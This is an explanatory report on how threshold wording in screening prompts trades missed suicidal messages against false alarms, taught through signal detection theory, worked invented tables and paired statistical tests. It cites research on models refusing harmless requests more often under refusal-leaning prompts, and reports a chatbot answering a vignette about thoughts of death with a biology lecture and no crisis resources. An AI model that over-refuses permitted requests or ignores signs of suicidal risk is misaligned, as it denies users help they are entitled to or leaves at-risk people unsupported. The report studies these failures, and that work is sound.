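# How conservative and hypersensitive prompt instructions change missed cases and false alarms in LLM mental-health screening

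## What does an LLM screener decide, and what counts as a mistake?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it is given. ChatGPT is the best-known example. An LLM can also follow an instruction to label a message instead of replying with conversation. In mental-health screening, the LLM reads something a person wrote, such as a forum post or a chatbot message, and marks it either as something that someone should look at or as needing no action.

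An LLM screener flags messages that deserve a second look, but it does not make a diagnosis. The clinician or crisis worker who reviews a flagged message may decide that nothing is wrong. A suicide screener can err by missing a message from someone who is thinking of ending their life, or by flagging someone who is only having a bad week. The wording of the instruction may change how often each mistake happens.

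### From message to action

A working screening instruction, or prompt, can be very short. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) includes one that a psychiatrist wrote. It starts by assigning the model the role of "clinical suicide risk assessment specialist". It then defines four severity levels in one line each, labels each level with a letter, and gives four example cases. For instance, someone asking how to help a suicidal friend belongs at the lowest level. The last line is an instruction to reply with only a single letter. The researchers' software sends the model this prompt with a post, and the model returns a letter.

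Whoever runs the system decides what happens after the LLM labels a post. A moderator may read the post, or the software may show its writer a crisis line number. With two labels, flag and no flag, the label directly determines the action. A scheme with four letters reduces to those two labels once the operator decides which letters should involve a person.

Older moderation tools return a numerical score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers action. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and that the company was tuning the thresholds in response. A prompted LLM that answers with one letter has no visible threshold to adjust, so any cut-off the operator has set is in the wording of the prompt.

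### From ordinary distress to a plan

Clinicians distinguish between kinds of suicidal thoughts and acts, rather than treating "suicidal" as a single condition that a person has or lacks. Many use the same measure, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which is a set of plain questions about these thoughts and acts. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, three American universities developed the scale for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and an interviewer needs no mental-health training to use it.

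The short form of the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* has six questions. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up, and then whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. If they answer yes to the second question, the interviewer asks three more: whether they have thought about how, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have begun to work out the details. Everyone is asked the last question, about anything they have done or prepared to do to end their life.

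A yes to only the first question indicates passive ideation, which means wishing to be dead or not to exist, without intent or a plan. The later questions help gauge danger. Posner, Brown, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, found that adolescents whose worst past ideation had included intent, with or without a plan, had about four times the risk of a later attempt associated with current ideation such as a wish to be dead.

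The table below places messages along this range and gives the response that Krishnan and colleagues describe for each level. The first three messages come from a set that a clinician wrote for their study, and the last two are illustrations.

| Where the message falls | Example | Usual clinical response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distress | "I feel hollow inside." | Make sure that help is available; nothing individual |
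| Passive ideation | "I am tired of being alive." | Talk with the person, plan for safety, follow up |
| Active thoughts, no plan | "I really want to die." | As for passive ideation |
| Active thoughts, with a method in mind | "I know how I would do it." | Prompt evaluation; limit access to means |
| Immediate plan, or an attempt | "It's tonight. Goodbye." | Emergency care |

The top two rows are the hardest to tell apart, and a sentence can easily fall on the line between them. "I feel hollow inside" counts as ordinary distress in the clinician's set, but the rubric that Krishnan and colleagues used for Reddit posts places hopelessness and emotional exhaustion one level up, with passive ideation.

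In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yesim Keskin typed sixty short clinical vignettes into Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as ordinary chat, with no screening prompt, and read the replies. One vignette, from the group for suicidal thoughts without a plan, read: "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." Gemini responded with a long account of the biology and customs of dying and offered no crisis resources. Keskin treated this as a serious failure, which seems fair given the vignette's label, though a curious student could have typed the same words. An interviewer using the C-SSRS would ask the next question to find out more, but a screener that sorts single messages has to decide from the message alone.

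The Columbia Lighthouse Project lets each organisation that uses the C-SSRS set the thresholds that decide what happens to a person after screening. Researchers who test a screener similarly have to choose a cutoff when they reduce the range to "suicidal" and "not suicidal". If a model does not flag "I am tired of being alive", its answer is a mistake in a study that counts passive ideation as suicidal, but correct in one that counts only active thoughts.

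### Counting the mistakes

Once clinicians have labelled a set of messages, a researcher can compare the model's answers with theirs. The clinician's judgment serves as the reference label, the answer against which the researcher scores the model. Take 100 messages, of which clinicians have labelled 20 suicidal and 80 not, and an invented screener with these results:

| | Clinician: suicidal (20) | Clinician: not suicidal (80) |
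|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 16 true positives | 8 false positives (false alarms) |
| Model does not flag | 4 false negatives (misses) | 72 true negatives |

Three measures come out of the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of clinician-positive messages that the model flags: 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. Computer scientists usually call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of clinician-negative messages that the model leaves alone: 72 / (72 + 8) = 90%.
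- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are clinician-positive: 16 / (16 + 8), or about 67%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that match the clinicians', is 88% here. This is not very informative, because a screener that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same messages while missing every suicidal writer. Precision also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how common true cases are. The same screener would have lower precision on a platform where a smaller share of people are suicidal.

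Now suppose the operator rewrites the prompt to encourage flagging, and the screener catches 19 of the 20 suicidal messages but also flags 24 of the other 80. Sensitivity rises to 95%, specificity falls to 70%, and precision falls to 44%. The screener catches three more true cases but raises sixteen more false alarms. The new prompt has changed the screener's operating point, which is its sensitivity and specificity under a given prompt.

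Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. According to Krishnan and colleagues, too weak a response can miss the short period in which quick evaluation and limits on access to lethal means save lives. Too strong a response can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation, or take away a place where the person felt safe to talk, and so discourage them from seeking help later. Large numbers of false alarms also wear down the people who review them.

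In such a table, a miss or a false alarm means that the LLM disagreed with a clinician about a text. Neither establishes whether the writer was safe or went on to attempt suicide.

### Three versions of one prompt

The following prompts are illustrations, and no study used them in this form. The neutral version might run:

> Read the message below. Answer FLAG if the writer appears to be having suicidal thoughts. Otherwise answer PASS.

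A conservative prompt is an instruction to flag only when the evidence of suicidal thinking is clear:

> Read the message below. Answer FLAG only if it contains clear evidence that the writer is having suicidal thoughts. If the evidence is unclear, answer PASS.

A hypersensitive prompt is an instruction to flag at any hint of it:

> Read the message below. Answer FLAG if it contains any hint, however slight or indirect, that the writer is having suicidal thoughts. Answer PASS only if there is no hint at all.

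The three prompts differ only in their threshold wording, which states how much evidence a flag requires. The neutral prompt's threshold is the word "appears", which is vague, so how much evidence is enough depends largely on the model's training. Read literally, the conservative prompt should flag "I really want to die" but not "I feel hollow inside", while the hypersensitive prompt might well flag both. It takes experiments to find out whether models follow such wording as a careful human reader would.

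An operator can also add a persona, a role or temperament for the model to adopt, such as "You are a cautious emergency physician." This sentence could go at the start of any of the three prompts. It contains no statement about evidence, so adding it is not the same as instructing the model to flag more messages. "Cautious" could describe a physician who dreads sending home a patient who then dies, or one who is slow to detain people who do not need it, and the two would flag different messages.

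Persona and threshold wording are separate parts of a prompt, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one affected the errors. Krishnan and colleagues separated them in one of their comparisons, on 516 Reddit posts, by keeping the specialist role and adding a sentence about what to do in doubtful cases.

### Two words that mislead

Krishnan and colleagues call the prompt with that added sentence "Conservative". The sentence tells the model to "choose the HIGHER level" when it is uncertain between two adjacent levels, which is conservative in the sense of being cautious about a patient's safety. In this report, conservative means reluctant to flag, so their prompt leans towards the hypersensitive end, though only mildly, since the instruction applies to doubtful cases between neighbouring levels and not to every faint hint. Anyone comparing results across papers has to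 read the prompt itself rather than rely on its name.

"Hypersensitive" has a similar problem. In research on language models, prompt hypersensitivity usually means that a model's answers change when someone rewords the prompt in a trivial way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews evidence that extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats. In one experiment it describes, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences.

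That kind of hypersensitivity is an instability in the model, whereas a hypersensitive prompt is a deliberate request for more flags. But rewriting a conservative prompt as a hypersensitive one also changes its length and punctuation, which may cause some of the difference in results. A researcher can check this by writing several paraphrases of each version and testing whether the difference between the versions persists.

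### Where the threshold matters outside the laboratory

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives an initial estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied that share to roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people.

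The estimate itself comes from a detection system with a threshold. OpenAI warned that the figures might change substantially as its definitions and methods developed, and said in a footnote that it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall. Its 0.05% figure for messages uses a looser standard than its figure for users because it counts implicit as well as explicit signs of suicidal thinking.

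The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol that refers users to crisis services if they express suicidal ideation, and must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they issued. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law doesn't specify what makes a method evidence-based or what counts as suicidal ideation. Developers therefore have to decide which signs count, and two companies with identical users could lawfully report very different totals.

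A second California law, Adam's Law, requires a stronger response, but only when the risk is more serious. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct route to a crisis line, or do both. An operator that used one hypersensitive prompt to comply with both laws would risk alerting parents about messages that called only for a helpline number.

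## Why can a change of wording move the two kinds of error?

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A screener that must answer FLAG or PASS might give FLAG a probability of 0.38 and PASS 0.57, with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of other tokens. The operator sees only the word PASS, but rewording the prompt changes the underlying probabilities.

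### The cut-off inside a one-word answer

To compare the two permitted answers, ignore all the other tokens and rescale:

normalised probability of FLAG = P(FLAG) / [P(FLAG) + P(PASS)] = 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.40

Software that always takes the likelier of two words will flag a message whenever this number is above 0.5. So a prompted screener has a numerical threshold, much like the older moderation tools, but nobody chose it, and it may suit the task badly.

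Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, measured how badly, using medical images. They put yes/no questions to MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 models, and recorded the normalised probability of "yes". For each question they found the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on one set of images, then tested it on another set. Three of their chest X-ray questions show the range of results:

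| Question | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | Chosen cut-off | Sensitivity / specificity at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the X-ray normal? | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.945 / 0.696 |
| Is there fluid around the lungs? | 0.700 / 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 / 0.792 |
| Is a support device visible? | 0.994 / 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 / 0.819 |

At the default cut-off, the model called every X-ray abnormal, but its probabilities still ranked the images well. A randomly chosen normal X-ray got a higher "yes" probability than a randomly chosen abnormal one about 92% of the time, which its answers alone did not show. When the task was to spot glaucoma in photographs of the eye, the equivalent figure was 49%, no better than chance, so no cut-off could have fixed the problem.

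For 11 of the 13 chest findings the best cut-off was below 0.5, which means the model answered "no" too often. The prompt's conservative wording may be partly responsible, since it told the model to answer "no" if the evidence was indeterminate. It can't be the whole explanation, because the support-device question came with the same instruction and the model almost always answered "yes". The researchers did not vary the instruction, and they studied images. Their result is good evidence that hidden thresholds exist and can be far from the best value, but it doesn't show that wording moves them, or where they are for suicidal messages.

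Models can also favour one answer by default when the input is text. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models short written summaries of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was HIGH or LOW. With no guidance about errors, Qwen-2.5-7B answered HIGH for 98% of the patients with diabetes and 72% of those without. The other three models also leaned towards HIGH, to different degrees.

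### A push on the odds

The effect of wording is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(FLAG) / P(PASS). Log-odds are positive when FLAG is more likely than PASS, negative when it is less likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. The message above, with P(FLAG) = 0.40, has log-odds of about −0.41.

Suppose a hypersensitive instruction adds 1 to the log-odds of every message. This message rises to +0.59, its normalised probability becomes 0.64, and the screener flags it. Keeping the neutral prompt and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.27 would have the same effect. A conservative instruction that subtracts 1 is equivalent to raising the cut-off to 0.73. Because each instruction shifts every message by the same amount, the messages stay in the same order from least to most suspicious, and only the line between PASS and FLAG moves.

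Signal detection theory describes this situation with two overlapping curves. In this example, each message has a score for how suicidal it looks to the screener. Scores for messages of ordinary distress follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores for suicidal messages follow N(2,1). Suicidal messages score higher on average, but the curves overlap, so any cut-off will leave some suicidal messages below it or some ordinary distress above it, and usually both.

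| Prompt | Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.067 | +0.5 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Hypersensitive | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Going from the conservative to the hypersensitive prompt cuts misses from 31 to 7 in every 100 suicidal messages and raises false alarms from 7 to 31 in every 100 other messages. The screener tells suicidal messages from others equally well under both prompts, so the change in wording only exchanges misses for false alarms.

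Two formulas give this from the error rates alone. Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

- d' = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)
- c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures discrimination. In the conservative row it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and the other two rows also give 2. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a bias against flagging. The invented screener whose sensitivity rose from 80% to 95% while its specificity fell from 90% to 70% fits the same pattern. Its d′ barely changes, from 2.1 to 2.2, while c drops from 0.2 to −0.6.

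### Three things a new prompt may do

The words "clear evidence" and "any hint" are meant to move the threshold. When only the threshold moves, sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise or fall together, and d' does not change.

A prompt may also change discrimination. If better instructions moved the two curves from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations apart, a cut-off midway between them would give a sensitivity of 0.89 and a false-positive rate of 0.11. Both error rates would fall, which moving the threshold alone cannot achieve. A confusing prompt could raise both.

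The new wording may instead change what the model measures. Replacing "suicidal thinking" with "distress" makes the model score the messages on a different scale. "I feel hollow inside" would now score near the top. A calm farewell, such as "I've made my peace with it, thank you for everything," may score lower because it contains little open distress. If clinicians labelled the messages for suicidal thinking, the new prompt will probably produce more false alarms and some new misses, and its d' will be lower. A researcher who saw only the extra flags might mistake the prompt for a hypersensitive one.

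Error rates alone can't show whether a prompt has made the model worse at judging the right target or led it to judge the wrong target well, but comparing which messages each version flags helps. If the wording only moves the threshold, the hypersensitive version will also flag every message that the conservative version flags. If it flags new messages but leaves out some of those, the wording has changed how the model ranks the messages, not just the threshold.

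### How far instructions move the probabilities

The most direct test of these ideas comes from research on refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They counted refusing a harmful request as a correct detection and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message. Some prompts stressed answering, some stressed refusing, and others stressed asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Changing the prompt affected c much more than d', and every model was more inclined to refuse under the prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering.

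They also wrote each type of prompt at three levels of detail: a vague priority, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases, such as "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". The default closely resembles the sentence about doubtful cases that Krishnan and colleagues added to their suicide-risk prompt. As the detail increased, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d' stayed nearly constant at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. By the same formulas, the vague version corresponds to refusing roughly 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the most detailed version to refusing roughly 80% and 6%. This change is small compared with the one in the invented example. But the averages include prompts that were not mainly about refusing, so a default specifically about flagging could have a larger effect.

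Discrimination also varied slightly. It was lowest under the prompts that stressed evidence, at 2.25, compared with 2.46 under those that stressed answering. This only weakly suggests that demanding evidence may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the direction of the differences varied from model to model. Refusing a harmful request is also a different task from recognising a suicidal message.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly measured how a change of wording shifts the log-odds. The task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and the prompt included a sentence giving AI's share of the texts as either 20% or 80%. This is information about how common the cases are rather than an instruction about evidence, but it should work in the same way. If the stated share changed from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of AI authorship by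 2.77 for every text.

Six base models, which had learned only to predict text, shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average. Each shifted by nearly the same amount for every text, which is close to the constant push described above. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied considerably between texts. It also depended on phrasing. In one of these models, naming the human share before the AI share reduced the shift from 10.65 to 5.61. Deployed screeners are assistants, not base models, so an operator should expect a strong push that varies across messages. Even so, the two-curve description fit fairly well. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to test it, the criterion moved every time, and d' changed by only 0.10 on average.

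A change of wording can also move the answer in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues told their models how many times worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, or the reverse. Raising that number from 2 to 20 should push the answer towards HIGH when the miss is the worse error, and towards LOW when the false alarm is. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did both. In eight of the 12, the log-odds moved mostly in one direction whichever error was described as worse, as if the models were reacting to the number and not to its meaning. Saying that the two errors were equally bad pushed all four models towards LOW. That may be a sensible correction, given how strongly they had leaned towards HIGH, but it shows that a sentence with no stated preference can still move the threshold.

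### The neutral prompt has a lean too

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine from answers given without step-by-step reasoning, 18 said yes less often than the facts warranted, and nearly all of those tested with rephrased questions still did. Two releases of one Mistral model, identical in size, differed, with one leaning towards yes and the other towards no. An operator who updates the model but keeps the prompt may therefore get a different balance of misses and false alarms.

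Part of such a lean may come from a bias toward a particular word or label rather than from the evidence. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question to "Is using the tool a mistake?", they found that four of the 16 models they tested had leaned against acting mainly because of a bias toward the word "No". The other twelve still leaned against acting after the researchers allowed for that bias. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports a similar problem with letters, where swapping which of A and B stood for "true" greatly changed the probability of the same answer. A screener that answers FLAG or PASS could have a similar bias, and swapping the labels is an easy way to check.

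There is also some evidence on why trivial rewording changes a model's answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, traced prompts with the same meaning through the layers of small models and found that the models' internal representations of them grew further apart instead of converging. In most of the models, the template around a multiple-choice question accounted for more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. This fits the idea that a template shifts the answers to all questions in a similar way, but it isn't conclusive, because a template can raise the raw scores of all the answer options together without changing which one the model chooses.

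### Where the picture may fail for text

The curves above have equal widths, but real ones may not. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all three models he tested on factual questions. In suicide screening, the "suicidal" curve could plausibly be the wider one, because it covers messages ranging from a passing wish not to wake up to a final goodbye. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1. Moving the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 then lowers the calculated d' from 1.8 to 1.5, even though the curves haven't moved. A modest change in d' between two prompts therefore doesn't prove that discrimination changed.

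The effect of wording also depends on how close the model's probabilities already are to 0 or 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that between 68% and 96% of an LLM's yes/no verdicts on mathematics problems had a "yes" probability close to 0 or 1. A message with a FLAG probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.9, and a push of +1 raises that probability only to about 0.003. If most messages have probabilities this extreme, mild threshold wording will change very few answers. Stronger wording may change many at once, because pushes as large as those Laubrock measured in assistant models can move a message's probability from near one extreme to near the other. However, the criterion did not move at all in a third of his 72 comparisons, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both versions of the sentence.

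Bunched values can still be ranked, and *Auditing the Judge* counted between 137 and 1,686 distinct values in each set of verdicts. But bunching makes a good cut-off hard to set, and a change of wording can easily make it wrong. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, looked for the best cut-off when models judged whether a fact-check was relevant to a social media post. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best cut-off was 0.78 with a bare question, 0.87 with a description of the task, and 0.08 once they added worked examples.

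Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't give a finer scale. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested this on 25 model-dataset pairs and found between 1 and 13 usable levels of confidence in each.

The hardest case is a model that reasons before it answers. It might write that the message mentions exhaustion but no wish to die, and then write PASS. By then the reasoning has largely determined the answer, so the probability of the last word reflects what the model has just written more than how doubtful the message was. Wienholt and colleagues expect reasoning to skew the final probabilities in this way, and Vykopal and colleagues left their reasoning prompts out of the search for cut-offs because the verdict could appear anywhere in the reply. A phrase such as "clear evidence" can affect which details the model mentions,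 how it interprets them and what it concludes, and all of these may change if the same message is run again. Researchers can still calculate d' and c from the model's final answers, but those figures describe its overall behaviour rather than a single cut-off.

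## How is the trade-off measured against clinicians' labels?

To measure the effect of threshold wording, a researcher sends the same messages to the same model under every prompt, changing only the instruction. Statisticians call this a paired design because each message gets one answer per prompt, which lets the researcher compare answers message by message. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, describes this design as the most efficient way to compare two diagnostic tests, since it keeps differences between patients from obscuring differences between the tests.

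### Running the comparison

1. Choose the messages, and have clinicians label them without seeing any model's answers. The set needs ordinary distress as well as suicidal thinking. Krishnan and colleagues took all 516 of their Reddit posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis. Results on those posts show how well a prompt grades severity, but not how often it would flag someone who is only having a bad week.
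2. Fix the exact version of the model, because two releases under one name can lean in opposite directions.
3. Fix the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature. At zero the software takes the likeliest token, and higher values make the choice more random. Cacioli found that temperature affected both discrimination and the criterion, so a change in it could pass for an effect of wording.
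4. Fix the output format, and decide beforehand how to count a reply that is neither FLAG nor PASS. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, a study of LLMs that screen research papers, recommend counting such a reply as a flag, since a person would have to look at the item anyway. Leaving these replies out can make an unreliable prompt look better than it is.
5. Run every message under every prompt, each time in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
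6. Publish all four counts for each prompt: true positives, misses, false alarms and true negatives. Only 7 of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined did so in full.

Suppose a researcher follows these steps with 1,000 messages, of which clinicians have labelled 200 suicidal and 800 not. Besides a conservative and a hypersensitive prompt, the researcher tries a revised prompt that explains more clearly what counts as suicidal thinking. The results here are invented:

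| Prompt | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 138 | 62 | 53 | 747 | 69.0% | 93.4% |
| Hypersensitive | 187 | 13 | 247 | 553 | 93.5% | 69.1% |
| Revised | 170 | 30 | 53 | 747 | 85.0% | 93.4% |

### Did the threshold move, or did the screener improve?

The formulas for d' and c use only the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is 53/800 = 0.066 for the conservative prompt and 247/800 = 0.309 for the hypersensitive one.

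- Conservative: d' = z(0.690) − z(0.066) = 0.50 + 1.50 = 2.0, and c = +0.50
- Hypersensitive: d' = z(0.935) − z(0.309) = 1.51 + 0.50 = 2.0, and c = −0.51
- Revised: d' = z(0.850) − z(0.066) = 1.04 + 1.50 = 2.5, and c = +0.23

The hypersensitive prompt catches 49 more suicidal messages and raises 194 more false alarms, but d' is the same, so only the threshold has moved. The revised prompt catches 32 more suicidal messages than the conservative prompt with no extra false alarms, so it is the better screener. Its c is lower even though it flags the same number of non-suicidal messages, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts when they move apart.

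Because these estimates come from a limited number of messages, the 95% confidence interval around each d' extends 0.2 to 0.3 on either side, by the usual approximation. A difference of 0.5 between two d' values is therefore fairly convincing, but a difference of 0.1 would be weak evidence of a real difference.

The formula gives no finite d' if a prompt catches every suicidal message, because z(1) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore used the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags in each group and 1 to the size of the group. A perfect 200 out of 200 becomes 200.5/201, with a z of 2.8, while a perfect 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5/21, with a z of 2.0. The same perfect hit rate gives a d' about 0.8 lower on the smaller set, so corrected values from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. In their own study, the three proprietary models answered only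 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, compared with 850 for the open models.

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can estimate d' without relying on any one cut-off. Laubrock used the formula d' = √2 × z(AUC), where AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen suicidal message gets a higher FLAG probability than a randomly chosen message from the other group. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d' of about 2.

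### Why accuracy and F1 can stay flat

Many papers report a single figure instead of the four counts, such as accuracy (the share of answers that match the clinicians') or F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and ignores the true negatives:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses)

In the example, the conservative prompt has an accuracy of 88.5% and an F1 of 0.71, against 74.0% and 0.59 for the hypersensitive prompt. The conservative prompt's lead on both measures depends on the proportion of messages that are suicidal. If half were suicidal and the error rates stayed the same, both prompts would have an accuracy of 81%, and the hypersensitive prompt would have the higher F1, at 0.83 against 0.79. If 38% were suicidal, both would have an F1 of 0.77. A paper that reported only F1 for that mix would show no effect of wording, even though the hypersensitive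 prompt had cut the miss rate by four-fifths and more than quadrupled the false-positive rate.

In practice, too, models with similar overall scores can make very different errors. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which LLMs searched about 4,500 papers for the 172 that belonged in a medical review. One model found 47 of them with 82 false alarms, and another found 82 with 281 false alarms, yet both had an F1 of 0.31. Dong and colleagues report a similar case from tests of whether models can judge when to call a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

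When there are more than two labels, researchers often use macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word counts had the second-highest accuracy of all the methods, 57%, but it never chose "ideation", the rarest of the four levels, and its macro F1 was only 0.40. Macro F1 falls when a method neglects a label, but it doesn't show whether the method mostly chose levels that were too high or too low.

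### Comparing answers message by message

McNemar's test checks whether two prompts differ by more than chance would explain. It uses only the messages on which they disagree. The totals above don't determine how many of those there are, so suppose the 200 suicidal messages divide like this:

| | Hypersensitive: flag | Hypersensitive: no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: flag | 134 | 4 |
| Conservative: no flag | 53 | 9 |

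The 57 disagreements split 53 to 4, but they would split roughly evenly if the wording had no effect on sensitivity. The test statistic, with a small correction for whole-number counts, is (|53 − 4| − 1)² / (53 + 4) = 40.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 40 almost never. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity, calculated with the method Roldán-Nofuentes recommends, is 18 to 31 percentage points.

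The researcher then repeats the test on the 800 other messages. Suppose the hypersensitive prompt alone flags 202 of these and the conservative prompt alone flags 8. The statistic is 177, and the rise in the false-positive rate is between 21 and 27 percentage points. Two tests are more likely than one to produce a significant result by chance, so Roldán-Nofuentes advises testing sensitivity and specificity jointly first. For the separate comparisons in samples of 1,000 or more, the same paper recommends the related Wald test, which leads to the same conclusion here.

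A better screener, by contrast, catches more cases without a detectable rise in false alarms. Suppose the revised prompt catches 42 suicidal messages that the conservative prompt misses, and misses 10 that it catches. The gain in sensitivity is then 9 to 23 points. If each prompt also raises 20 false alarms that the other does not, the statistical test shows no difference in specificity. Roldán-Nofuentes gives a real example from cardiology, with 871 patients. A history of chest pain detected 91% of coronary artery disease cases and an exercise test detected 83%, a clear difference, but their specificities of 75% and 74% were statistically indistinguishable.

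Researchers sometimes pool both groups and run the test once, on whether each answer was correct. In the example, the hypersensitive prompt corrects 61 of the conservative prompt's wrong answers but gets 206 of its right answers wrong, so the pooled test would favour the conservative prompt. That result mostly reflects the four-to-one mix of messages, and an evenly split set could show no difference. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used pooled accuracy to compare five LLMs on 555 interviews, with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews as the reference labels. The paper also calculated sensitivity and specificity. Testing pooled accuracy was a reasonable way to find which model was most often right, but it can't establish whether two models differ in how many cases they miss.

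Separate confidence intervals for each prompt also don't settle whether the prompts differ. Krishnan and colleagues report overlapping intervals for macro F1 under their three Gemini prompts, but overlapping intervals can hide a real difference when the model has judged the same posts under every prompt. A reader needs the paired answers to check. As *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out, one can rebuild the ordinary four-cell table from the paired table, but not the other way round. Researchers would therefore help readers most by publishing the model's answer to each message under each prompt.

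### Measures for graded severity

When clinicians use several levels of severity, some mistakes are worse than others. Quadratic-weighted kappa allows for this by weighting each mistake by the square of its distance. With four levels, a mistake of two levels counts four times as much as a mistake of one, and a mistake of three levels counts nine times as much. The measure then compares the total with what chance agreement would produce:

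κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Adjacent accuracy is the share of answers within one level of the clinician's.

Adjacent accuracy looks high even for poor methods. On the posts that Krishnan and colleagues used, random guessing would score 59%. Based on their counts of posts at each level, giving every post the second-highest level would score 75%, but with a kappa of zero.

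Neither kappa nor adjacent accuracy distinguishes answers that are too high from those that are too low. OpenAI's moderation tool had a slightly higher kappa on these posts than GPT-4o-mini with the psychiatrist's prompt (0.60 against 0.57) and about the same adjacent accuracy (86% against 85%). Yet it put 69 of the 123 posts at the second-highest level into the top one, which is for attempts and immediate danger. A one-level mistake can also determine whether anyone looks at a message. If an operator flags everything above the lowest level, a model that puts passive ideation at the lowest level has missed it, but adjacent accuracy counts the answer as correct.

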